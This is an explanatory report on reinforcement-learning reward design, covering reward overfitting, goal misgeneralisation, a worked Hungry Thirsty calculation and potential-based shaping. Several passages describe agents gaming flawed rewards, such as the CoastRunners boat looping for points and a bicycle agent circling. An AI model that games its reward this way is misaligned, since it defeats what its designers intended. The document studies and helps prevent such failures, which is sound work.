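# Reward functions that work in an easy environment and fail in a harder or larger one

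## Rewards, task metrics and harder environments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a computer program, to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets how much reward the agent gets at each step. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how people design reward functions, using a small grid world with food and water. Under one designer's reward function, the agent goes back and forth between the food and water when they are close together. When they are far apart, the agent stays at the water and remains hungry, though it is never thirsty for long.

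Several faults can leave an agent stuck like this. Telling them apart requires distinguishing the behaviour that would earn the most reward from the behaviour the agent learned.

### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) sets out in its standard form. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (for example, its position on a grid and whether it is hungry) and picks an action. The transition dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function returns a number for the step. The agent's policy gives the probability that it picks each action in each state.

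A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the agent tries to maximise the expected discounted return over it:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives after fifteen steps adds 0.86 to the return if $\gamma = 0.99$, but less than 0.04 if $\gamma = 0.8$. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Because the return is a sum, a small reward available at every step may outweigh a large one that the agent rarely collects.

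### Why designers replace the task metric

The task metric measures what the designer wants. Booth and colleagues write it as $M(\tau)$, a number for each whole trajectory $\tau$. In the water-and-food task, it is the number of time steps on which the agent is fed. Only some metrics convert directly into a reward function, and the resulting function is often sparse, meaning that it rewards only success.

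*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains why sparse rewards are hard to learn from in tasks where the only reward is a 1 for reaching a goal. Every unsuccessful trajectory has the same total reward, so an agent that nearly reached the goal gets the same feedback as one that moved away from it, and nothing guides the search before the first success. After a success, the agent still has to work out which of its many actions contributed to it.

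Designers therefore tend to train on a dense reward, which also gives credit for steps that seem to lead toward success. The reward the agent trains on is called the designed reward, or in many papers the proxy reward. It often includes a subgoal bonus, which is extra reward for an intermediate condition such as not being thirsty. It also commonly includes a bonus for getting closer to a target. Zhang points out that straight-line distance often misstates progress, because there is rarely a straight path from the agent to where it should go. This error hardly matters in an empty room, but in a maze the same bonus can draw the agent into a dead end near the goal.

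Potential-based shaping adds the discounted change in some function of the state to the reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Other additions are not guaranteed to do so. A subgoal bonus in particular rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a small constructed example of a reward learned from human choices, that even slightly confusing means with ends can produce severe misalignment.

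Of 24 expert practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92 per cent had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still finds that best practices for reward design have had relatively little attention. Trial and error means running the reward in an environment, looking at what the agent does, and adjusting, so the choice of environment matters a good deal.

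### Valid rewards and reward overfitting

An environment configuration is one version of a task's environment, with a particular size, layout, dynamics or difficulty setting. A designed reward is valid in a configuration if its optimal policy there scores at least as well on the task metric as any other policy. It encodes the task if it is valid in every configuration that the task allows. An unchanged reward can therefore stop encoding a task when someone widens the range of configurations. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward suits them all.

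Whether a reward is valid depends on its optimum, not on how quickly an agent reaches it. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, use a slightly stricter notion and call a reward correct if its optimal policy is exactly the one the designer intended. They generated about ten million random reward functions for one environment, found 5,000 correct ones (0.05 per cent), and trained a standard algorithm on those. The algorithm learned the target behaviour faster with some correct rewards than with others. A designer might therefore change a reward either to fix its optimum or to speed up learning, and a change that helps with one can make the other worse.

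Reward overfitting concerns what agents learn in practice. Booth and colleagues borrow the idea from supervised learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training data and badly on new data. In their version the reward function takes the place of the model, and "learning contexts" take the place of the data. A learning context is a learning algorithm, its settings, and an environment without its reward. Let $D$ be the full range of learning contexts, $D_1$ the few in which the designer tuned the reward, and $\pi_{r,D}$ the policy that results from training with reward $r$ in contexts from $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if there is some alternative $r_2$ such that

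$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D}}[M(\tau)]$$

Agents trained on $r_1$ do better on the task metric than agents trained on $r_2$ in the settings the designer used for tuning, but worse on average over the whole range.

Because the definition compares rewards "on average", a reward that fails in hard layouts may not count as overfit if those layouts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r_1$ yields 60 fed steps in an easy layout and none in a hard one, while $r_2$ yields 50 and 30. If half of all layouts are hard, $r_1$ averages 30 fed steps and $r_2$ averages 40, so $r_1$ is overfit. If only a tenth are hard, the averages are 54 and 48, so $r_1$ is not overfit by this definition, although the agent still starves in the hard layouts.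 The definition also compares learned policies, so a reward that is valid everywhere can be overfit if it suits one algorithm. Finally, it treats the designer's test settings as independent draws from $D$, which Booth and colleagues admit is unrealistic, because a designer who has just tried a reward with one algorithm will probably next try it with the same algorithm and a few settings changed.

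### What "harder or larger" can mean

Longer distances are the clearest example of how a larger environment can make a reward function fail. They delay the reward for success, so discounting reduces its value, while any reward the agent can collect immediately keeps its full value. A larger environment may also have more states, which gives the agent more to explore and more places where the designed reward might not match the task metric.

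A new environment can contain features that were missing when the designer wrote the reward. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, ran a user study in which each environment contained between two and all five of the features relevant to the task. A designer who has never seen a feature has no reason to give it a sensible weight. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The reward gives no weight to vases, which is harmless in a room without them, but if a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over.

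An environment's dynamics can change even when it looks the same. A reward for knocking down a target causes little trouble if the target stays down, but if the target pops up again after a few seconds, the agent can keep knocking it down and collecting the reward until the episode ends.

Finally, success can become rarer, even if the optimum doesn't change. In a huge maze, a sparse reward for reaching the goal may still be valid but useless for training, because the agent never reaches the goal by chance. Greater distance often both changes the optimum and makes success rarer, so an agent's poor behaviour after a move to a larger grid is weak evidence of the cause.

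A reward can also fail because the learner is stronger or trains for longer, even if the environment stays the same. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm may find an intricate, unintended solution to a slightly misspecified task, where a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer meant. The optimal policy was wrong from the start, and the better algorithm gets nearer to it. In a harder environment, the optimal policy itself may change. These two causes are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together in practice. Amodei and colleagues expected the exploitation of flawed rewards to become more common "as agents and environments increase in complexity". The distinction matters to designers because a reward tested only with a weak learner may be invalid even in the easy environment where it seems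 to work.

### Three reasons for a poor policy, and a check

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents partly by whether the formal objective was wrong or the system learned badly from a correct one. Maximising a wrong objective would do harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. An agent may do poorly in a harder environment for two similar reasons, among others. The reward may be invalid there, or it may be valid but the algorithm fails to find a good policy in the time it has, which is a learning failure.

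Later work added goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy that learned under a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in a new environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a failure in which the agent earns little reward in the new environment but still acts as if it were optimising something. In the paper's best-known example, an agent that had learned to reach a coin at the far end of every level ran past the coin when the researchers moved it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new environment, at least after a little tuning. Otherwise the agent has lost its competence, which is a different and usually less harmful failure.

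In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, only the episode length changes, and the reward is correct at both lengths. An agent earns a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster; shields protect it but earn nothing. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always around and shields are worth collecting, and then ran it for 200 steps. In the longer run, it kept gathering shields even after it had destroyed every monster, which it often did, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

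An agent that collects shields and an agent stuck at the water look much alike from the outside, because both are busy with something useless. To tell them apart, researchers can compute the optimal policy for the designed reward in the harder configuration, instead of using the policy the agent learned, and score it on the task metric.

Booth and colleagues did this with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the estimates settle. They computed one policy from the sparse task reward with $\gamma = 0.99$, and another from the designer's reward and the designer's own $\gamma$. They ran each policy for 100 test episodes with a fixed random seed and compared the average number of fed steps, without discounting. If the two averages matched, the reward was valid in that layout. The choice of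 discount factor can therefore determine whether a reward is valid, because it helps determine which policy is optimal. Just over half of the thirty experts in their study submitted rewards that failed this test in at least one layout.

If the reward passes, the fault lies in learning, and what remains is to compare the learned policy with the optimum.

| Reason | Reward's optimal policy, scored on the task metric | Learned policy in the harder environment |
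|---|---|---|
| Invalid reward | Worse than the best policy for the metric | May earn a great deal of designed reward |
| Learning failure | As good as the best | Earns too little designed reward, even after training there |
| Goal misgeneralisation | As good as the best | Earns too little designed reward after training elsewhere, while competently pursuing another goal |

The reasons can also combine: an agent may learn badly from a reward that was invalid to begin with.

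Value iteration needs a full list of states and known transition dynamics, which are available for a small grid but not for most real applications. Without them, a cruder test is to compare the total designed reward the learned policy earns with the total earned by a behaviour that clearly does the task. If the learned policy earns more designed reward but does worse on the task metric, the reward function ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order, and further training is unlikely to help. If the good behaviour earns more, the agent has failed to find a behaviour that the reward function already favours, and the reward function may still be sound.

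### Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behaviour that scores highly on the stated reward while defeating its purpose. Many others call it reward hacking, and definitions vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it as occurring whenever the proxy reward for some action in some state greatly exceeds the true reward. That seems too broad, because multiplying a good reward by a hundred would meet the condition without changing which policy is best. A definition based on the resulting behaviour avoids this problem. It also fits the diagnosis in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), which tries to prevent reward hacking by basing rewards on the designer's objectives instead of on intermediate behaviour.

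The standard historical example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), which described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but gives no direct reward for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

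OpenAI also reported that the agent scored more by looping than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. This is the cruder comparison just described, and by that test the reward was at fault. Krakovna and colleagues read the case in the same way, as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. But the behaviour also depended on the course. OpenAI attributed it to the layout of the targets, and the boat could keep scoring in the loop only because the targets reappeared. If they had stayed down once hit, the boat could have scored in the lagoon for only one lap, and the same scoring rule might well have led it to race.

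## A worked example: a bonus that fails beyond six steps

The agent that stays at the water and goes hungry comes from a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced it in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), and Booth and colleagues later modified it. Its rules are simple enough that a short calculation gives the distance beyond which a bonus for not being thirsty keeps the agent from eating.

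### The rules of Hungry Thirsty

Food sits in one randomly chosen corner of a square grid and water in another, and neither moves during an agent's lifetime. Walls block some moves, so the agent may have to take a detour between the two. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Drinking works only at the water. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. A meal keeps the agent fed for only one step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, and an agent that becomes thirsty at the food must walk back to the water before it can eat again.

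In Singh and colleagues' original version, the agent has a single run of 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid, and its moves sometimes fail. Booth and colleagues use episodes of 200 steps on a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid. The food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest 4 × 4 layouts and 9 in the hardest, compared with 5 and 16 on the 6 × 6 grid.

The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers describe it completely. Booth and colleagues write them as $[a, b, c, d]$:

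| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Fed** | $c$ | $d$ |

The task metric corresponds to the sparse reward $[0, 0, 1, 1]$. A designer who wants to encourage drinking sets $b$ above $a$. The gap $b - a$ is the subgoal bonus that a hungry agent gets for not being thirsty, and the agent can collect it without going near the food.

### Staying at the water or commuting

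This example compares two plans, staying and commuting. An agent that stays never leaves the water and drinks whenever it becomes thirsty. An agent that commutes sets off for the food, $L$ steps away, as soon as it has drunk. If it becomes thirsty on the way, it turns back at once. Otherwise, it eats until it becomes thirsty, then walks back and drinks. Commuting is the better plan under the task metric, because staying yields no fed steps.

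Neither paper gives a formula for the distance at which the two plans earn the same reward, so the derivation below is this report's own. It compares the plans' average reward per step, without discounting, in a task that never ends.

Staying is the easier plan to price. Since thirst strikes with probability 0.1 a step, a drink buys ten steps without thirst on average, counting the first. Each pays $b$. One thirsty step follows, which pays $a$ and on which the agent drinks again. The average is therefore

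$$S = \frac{10b + a}{11}$$

A commuting cycle runs from one drink to the next. It also contains ten steps without thirst on average, because walking and eating don't affect how soon thirst returns. What changes is the number of thirsty steps. If thirst strikes after $k$ steps of the outward walk, the agent needs $k$ steps to get back. If it strikes at the food, the agent needs all $L$. The probability that the agent is still not thirsty after $j$ steps is $0.9^j$, so the return walk takes on average

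$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{L-1} = 10\,(1 - 0.9^L)$$

steps. Adding the ten steps without thirst and the step on which the agent drinks, a cycle lasts $11 + 10(1 - 0.9^L)$ steps. If the agent never ate, the cycle would earn $10b + a + 10(1 - 0.9^L)\,a$.

Eating adds to this, but only if the agent reaches the food before thirst does, which has probability $0.9^L$. An agent that has just arrived can expect ten steps without thirst, counting the step of arrival. It is still hungry on that first step, so it gets nine fed steps that pay $d$ where it would otherwise have earned $b$. On one more step it is fed but thirst has just struck, and it earns $c$ where it would have earned $a$. The expected addition is

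$$0.9^L\,[\,9(d - b) + (c - a)\,]$$

Finally, subtract what the agent would have earned by staying at the water for the same length of time. The first eleven steps cancel, since staying also earns $10b + a$ over eleven steps. What remains is the walk back, on which the agent earns $a$ a step when it could have earned $S$. The difference $S - a$ works out to $\frac{10}{11}(b - a)$, and there are $10(1 - 0.9^L)$ such steps on average. The expected gain from one commuting cycle over staying is

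$$G(L) = 0.9^L\,[\,9(d - b) + (c - a)\,] - (1 - 0.9^L)\,\frac{100}{11}\,(b - a)$$

If $G(L)$ is positive, commuting earns more designed reward per step than staying, and if it is negative, the agent does better by never leaving the water.

The first term is the reward for eating, which shrinks towards zero as the food gets further away. The second is the bonus lost on thirsty walks home, which grows with distance towards a limit of $\frac{100}{11}(b - a)$. So however small the bonus is, losing it outweighs the reward for eating once the food is far enough away. The agent loses no bonus on the outward walk, because it earns $b$ wherever it stands while it is hungry but not thirsty. It loses the bonus only when it is thirsty and far from the water.

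### One designer's reward

Participant P23 in Booth and colleagues' study of expert reward designers submitted $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]$. The ranking of states looks sensible, with being fed and not thirsty best, being hungry and thirsty worst, and the other two in between.

Putting the numbers into the formula, the bracket is $9 \times 0.5 + 0.55 = 5.05$, and $\frac{100}{11} \times 0.55 = 5$, so

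$$G(L) = 5.05 \times 0.9^L - 5\,(1 - 0.9^L) = 10.05 \times 0.9^L - 5$$

This is positive up to $L = 6$ and negative from $L = 7$. Staying at the water earns 0.45 per step at any distance, and commuting compares as follows:

| Steps from water to food | Chance of arriving before thirst | P23's reward per step when commuting | Share of steps fed when commuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0.62 | 53% |
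| 6 | 53% | 0.47 | 34% |
| 7 | 48% | 0.44 | 29% |
| 9 | 39% | 0.39 | 23% |

Booth and colleagues used value iteration to show that this reward was valid with the food and water in adjacent corners and invalid with them in opposite corners, where the optimal policy leaves the agent hungry but not thirsty. The calculation is consistent with both findings, since the corners are 3 and 9 steps apart in the 4 × 4 grid that P23 used. At 9 steps, a commuting agent would be fed on nearly a quarter of its steps, or about 45 in an episode of 200, while the agent that maximises P23's reward is never fed. The reward per step differs by only about 0.06 between the two plans, so a small error in the designed reward greatly changes the task metric.

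P23 had foreseen the problem. According to Booth and colleagues, the participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", and that adding a negative reward for being both hungry and thirsty makes things worse, because the agent would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted a reward function with both features.

The diagnosis was close, but the problem is that the gap between $a$ and $b$ is too large relative to the reward for eating, not that $b$ is positive. Every term in the formula is a difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to all four numbers changes nothing. Subtracting 0.5 from each of P23's numbers gives $[-0.55, 0, 0, 0.5]$, which gives no reward for being hungry but not thirsty and still fails at seven steps. A designer who followed the advice literally might therefore remove the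 positive number without fixing the fault. Participants could set each number in increments of 0.05, and lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.35 with the rest unchanged would have made commuting the better plan at 9 steps as well.

### How far a given bonus works

The trade-off is easiest to see if the rest of the reward stays fixed. Take $[0, B, 1, 1]$, the sparse reward plus a bonus $B$ for being hungry but not thirsty. The formula simplifies to

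$$G(L) = 0.9^L\left(10 + \frac{B}{11}\right) - \frac{100}{11}\,B$$

The table shows the greatest distance at which commuting still beats staying, for three sizes of bonus and for two rewards that people or programs have chosen. The last two columns repeat the comparison using discounted returns, measured from just after a drink.

| Reward | No discounting | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
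| $[0, 0, 1, 1]$ (no bonus) | every distance | every distance | every distance |
| $[0, 0.01, 1, 1]$ | 44 | 42 | 19 |
| $[0, 0.1, 1, 1]$ | 22 | 22 | 12 |
| $[0, 0.5, 1, 1]$ | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| $[-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]$ (P23) | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| $[-0.05, -0.01, 1.0, 0.5]$ (Singh and colleagues' best) | 26 | 25 | 13 |

Without discounting, cutting a small bonus to a tenth of its size extends the distance over which it works by only about 22 steps. Each extra step lowers the chance of reaching the food before getting thirsty by a tenth, so the bonus has to shrink exponentially with distance. A designer who tunes a bonus in a small grid can't expect a modest reduction to be enough for a grid several times as wide.

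The requirement is easy to meet, though, if the designer knows the longest distance in advance. A bonus of 0.2 would work at 16 steps, the distance in the hardest layout of the 6 × 6 grid, and a bonus of 0.4 would work at 9 steps, the distance in the hardest layout of the 4 × 4 grid. Such a reward encodes the task as long as the grid does not get larger.

The last row comes from an automated search. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of the four numbers, trained agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns how much return to expect from each action in each state, and scored the agents by how often they were fed. The best reward gives agents only 0.04 more for being hungry alone than for being both hungry and thirsty. Performance was quite sensitive to the size of this gap, and some rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time but made that condition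 so rewarding that the agents did not eat often enough. By the formula, a gap of 0.04 with the search's other values is safe up to 26 steps, which is more than the 16 in Booth and colleagues' hardest layout. The search did not use this formula, but it sampled food and water positions at random, so a reward that left agents at the water in layouts where food and water were far apart would have scored badly on average.

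### A bonus in the other direction

A designer might make $b$ lower than $a$, perhaps to discourage the agent from idling at the water. The formula then gives a positive gain at every distance, so commuting always beats staying. But the agent now earns the most by never drinking, because it receives $a$ on every step while it stays thirsty.

Compare a commuting cycle with that. Thirsty steps on the walk home pay $a$ under both plans, so they cancel. The ten steps without thirst pay $b$ where the agent could have had $a$, a loss of $10(a - b)$. Eating adds the same amount as before. The gain over never drinking is

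$$0.9^L\,[\,9(d - b) + (c - a)\,] - 10\,(a - b)$$

Again, only the first term vanishes with distance. One example is the reward function $[-0.05, -0.1, 1.0, 0.5]$, which came second among 5,196 when Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with $\gamma = 0.99$. Without discounting, it works up to 24 steps, beyond which the agent earns more reward by staying thirsty.

A bonus in either direction therefore fails at some distance, and only $b = a$ works at every distance, provided that eating is worth more than being hungry. The gain over both alternatives is then $0.9^L\,[\,9(d - a) + (c - a)\,]$, which shrinks with distance but never changes sign. The reward that came first in the same search, $[-0.05, -0.05, 0.5, 0.5]$, has this form. It is the sparse reward multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 then subtracted from every entry, so it ranks policies exactly as the task metric does.

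### Why designers add the bonus anyway

Although $b = a$ is the only safe choice at every distance, people choose other values because the formula compares finished plans, and an agent at the start of training has no plan. It has to reach the food by chance while it isn't thirsty, and choose to eat, before it gets any sign that eating is rewarded.

Distance makes this much less likely. Suppose the water and food are at opposite ends of a plain corridor and the agent picks among its six actions at random. After a drink, it has about a one in eight chance of reaching food 3 steps away before thirst returns. At 9 steps, the chance is about one in 900. (These figures are also calculated, not measured.) A trained agent that walks straight to the food would succeed 73 per cent of the time at 3 steps and 39 per cent at 9, so distance lowers the random agent's success rate by a far larger factor.

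Drinking is a further obstacle because it earns no sparse reward. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) uses Hungry Thirsty as a test for this reason. According to the paper, most existing methods for designing rewards automatically depend on actions that earn reward directly, such as eating, and have difficulty with actions like drinking that only make later reward possible. A bonus for not being thirsty gives the agent a reason to drink before it has ever eaten.

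*Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) provides some direct evidence that extra reward matters more as a grid grows. In one experiment, the reward that agents obtained without shaping fell rapidly between a 3 × 3 and a 4 × 4 grid, while with shaping it fell much less as the grid grew. The shaping was potential-based, so the result supports guiding the agent but not the particular kind of bonus P23 used.

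Singh and colleagues' results are harder to dismiss, because their extra reward was the same kind as P23's. Every reward that beat the best eating-only reward included a penalty for thirst. Rewards that paid a positive amount for being fed and zero for everything else did very poorly, although their optimal policy is the right one. The researchers suggest this is because such rewards are never negative. Their agents began with estimates close to zero, so a small negative reward makes actions an agent has tried look worse than ones it hasn't, which pushes it to explore. If so, part of the best reward's advantage comes from its negative values rather than from the bonus.

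Booth and colleagues' search supports the same conclusion, since the best reward function it found has negative rewards for hunger and no bonus. However, the two searches differ in more than one way. Booth and colleagues trained over repeated 200-step episodes. Their grid of values also excluded positive gaps smaller than 0.05, so they never tested the reward that Singh and colleagues found best. They still report that rewarding the agent for not being thirsty, or punishing it for being hungry, lets many algorithms learn the task faster and more easily, although the sparse reward alone is often enough.

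A designer therefore has more reason to add a large bonus when the food is farther away, because a beginner hardly ever reaches it. But at that distance the bonus is also more likely to make eating not worth the trip.

### What the calculation leaves out

Discounting generally shortens the break-even distance in these examples. The effect is slight at $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard setting in Booth and colleagues' experiments, but at $\gamma = 0.8$ a bonus of 0.01 stops working at 20 steps instead of 45. For P23's reward, the discount factor makes little difference to the comparison with the study. Even at $\gamma = 0.5$ the break-even distance is 3 steps, and the reward still works in adjacent corners and fails in opposite ones.

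The formula also assumes that the task never ends. Episodes last 200 steps, so a trip that starts near the end may not be worthwhile, and the agent can't adjust for this because its state doesn't include the time remaining. The larger distances in the table are also long relative to an episode. With food 44 steps away, a commuting agent would be fed on only about one step in 215, which is less than one step per episode on average.

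The order of events within a step also matters slightly. The calculation assumes that an agent at the water drinks only after it becomes thirsty, so it is thirsty on one step in eleven. If it could prevent thirst by drinking constantly, staying at the water would earn $b$ on every step, and P23's reward would fail from six steps onwards instead of seven. In Singh and colleagues' version, moves sometimes fail, so the walk takes more steps on average than there are squares to cross, and a bonus would also stop working at a shorter distance on the map.

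## What the theorems say about moving a reward to another environment

The thirst bonus in Hungry Thirsty stops working when the food is far enough away, because the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly at the water. A bonus that the agent has to give back would avoid this problem, and a designer can build one without knowing how far away the food is. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which additions to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment.

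Their theorem assumes that the designer starts from a correct reward. Later results on inferring a reward from behaviour in one environment and then using it in another are much less encouraging.

### A bonus the agent has to give back

The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following to the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$:

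$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves to a lower one. Over three steps, the discounted extra reward is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)]$$

The middle terms cancel and leave $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. Over $n$ steps, the sum is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, so the extra reward adds up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. In lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters because trained agents are rarely exactly optimal.

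This argument doesn't use transition probabilities. The terms cancel along every trajectory, whether the grid is 4 × 4 or a hundred times as wide. If the original reward encodes the task, the original reward plus $F$ does too, but adding $F$ won't repair an original reward that is invalid in some layout.

To put the thirst bonus in this form, let $\Phi$ be $B$ when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. The table compares the result with the earlier version, which gave a bonus of $B$ for every step that ended without thirst.

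| What happens on the step | Standing bonus | Potential-based, $\gamma = 1$ | Potential-based, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drinks and stops being thirsty | $B$ | $B$ | $0.99B$ |
| The agent stays free of thirst | $B$ | 0 | $-0.01B$ |
| Thirst returns | 0 | $-B$ | $-B$ |
| The agent stays thirsty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, an agent that stays at the water earns an average of $10B$ from the standing bonus between drinks, and $B - B = 0$ from the potential-based bonus. The potential-based bonus also sums to zero over a commuting agent's longer cycle. When it is added to the sparse reward $[0, 0, 1, 1]$, the gain from commuting is therefore just the gain from eating, $10 \times 0.9^L$, which is positive at every distance $L$. A beginner still receives $B$ the first time it drinks, before it has ever eaten.

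The same reasoning explains an older failure. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1, a move towards the goal adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One move forward and one move back give a total of 1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If the move back also subtracts 3, as a potential would require, the total is −2. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that are not derived from a potential. A quick way to find such a bonus is to look for a loop that returns the agent to the same state with a net gain in reward.

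### The end of the episode and the discount factor

If an episode ends after $n$ steps, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore require $\Phi$ to be 0 in every terminal state, so that the last step subtracts the potential of the state before it. Suppose $\Phi$ rises near a goal, and a pit beside the goal ends the episode. Unless the potential in the pit is 0, the agent keeps its reward for getting close to the goal, and it may earn more by falling in than by looking for a way around.

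In Hungry Thirsty the leak is small. An agent that is not thirsty at the end of the 200-step episode keeps at most $B$ in total, whereas the standing bonus gives an idle agent an undiscounted total of about $182B$.

The $\gamma$ in $F$ must also match the agent's discount factor. The obvious bonus, which adds $B$ when the agent drinks and subtracts $B$ when thirst returns, is correct only for $\gamma = 1$. If the agent discounts, this version gives it an extra $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ per step, which is a constant bonus of $(1-\gamma)B$ while the agent is not thirsty. With $B = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus is 0.005, too small to matter on a 6 × 6 grid. With $\gamma = 0.8$ it is 0.1, and by the same kind of calculation as before, the agent does better staying at the water once the food is at least 13 steps away.

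### In what sense the condition is necessary

Ng and colleagues also prove that any change to the reward that doesn't have the potential-based form may make a suboptimal policy optimal, unless the change only multiplies the whole reward by a positive number or the designer assumes something further about the task.

The word "may" matters because the result does not imply that a standing bonus does harm in the designer's own environment. A small enough standing bonus works everywhere on the 6 × 6 grid, and a designer who knows that the grid will never get larger has made the kind of further assumption that the theorem allows for. The converse matters to designers who can't put a limit on the environments their agent will meet.

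Some additions to a reward are potential-based even though they don't look it. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward corresponds to a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. This agrees with the earlier finding that adding one number to all four entries of a Hungry Thirsty reward changes nothing. But in a task that ends on success, the potential has to be 0 at the end, so it can't be the same in every state, and a positive constant gives the agent a reason to delay finishing.

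### Safe does not mean fast

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will learn quickly. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore lists invariance (leaving the optimal policies unchanged) and informativeness (speeding up learning) as separate properties of a good reward.

How much a potential helps depends on how well it estimates the optimal value function $V^*$, the expected return from each state under an optimal policy. If $\Phi = V^*$, every optimal action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. However, a designer who knew $V^*$ would not need to train the agent. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, describes the case $\Phi = V^*$ and traces a result similar to the theorem back to Porteus in 1975.

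Ng and colleagues used rough estimates for the potential. In one of their grid worlds, each step gives a reward of −1, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential to minus the grid distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another, the agent has to collect four flags in order before it reaches the goal. For that one, they multiplied an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly by the fraction of the subgoals still to come. Both potentials depend on distances in the particular grid, so a designer can recompute them for a larger one.

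Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several algorithms, an agent that trains with the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that trains without it but starts with estimates set by $\Phi$. The potential is in effect a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects it.

A poorly chosen potential can still slow learning a lot. If the potential is based on straight-line distance, an agent in a maze earns reward on the way into a dead end near the goal and loses it on the way out. The optimal policy still leaves the dead end, but an agent early in training may take a long time to learn to do so. In a harder maze, a bad potential can therefore cause a learning failure, but it can't make a valid reward invalid. A learning failure is the lesser problem because more training may overcome it.

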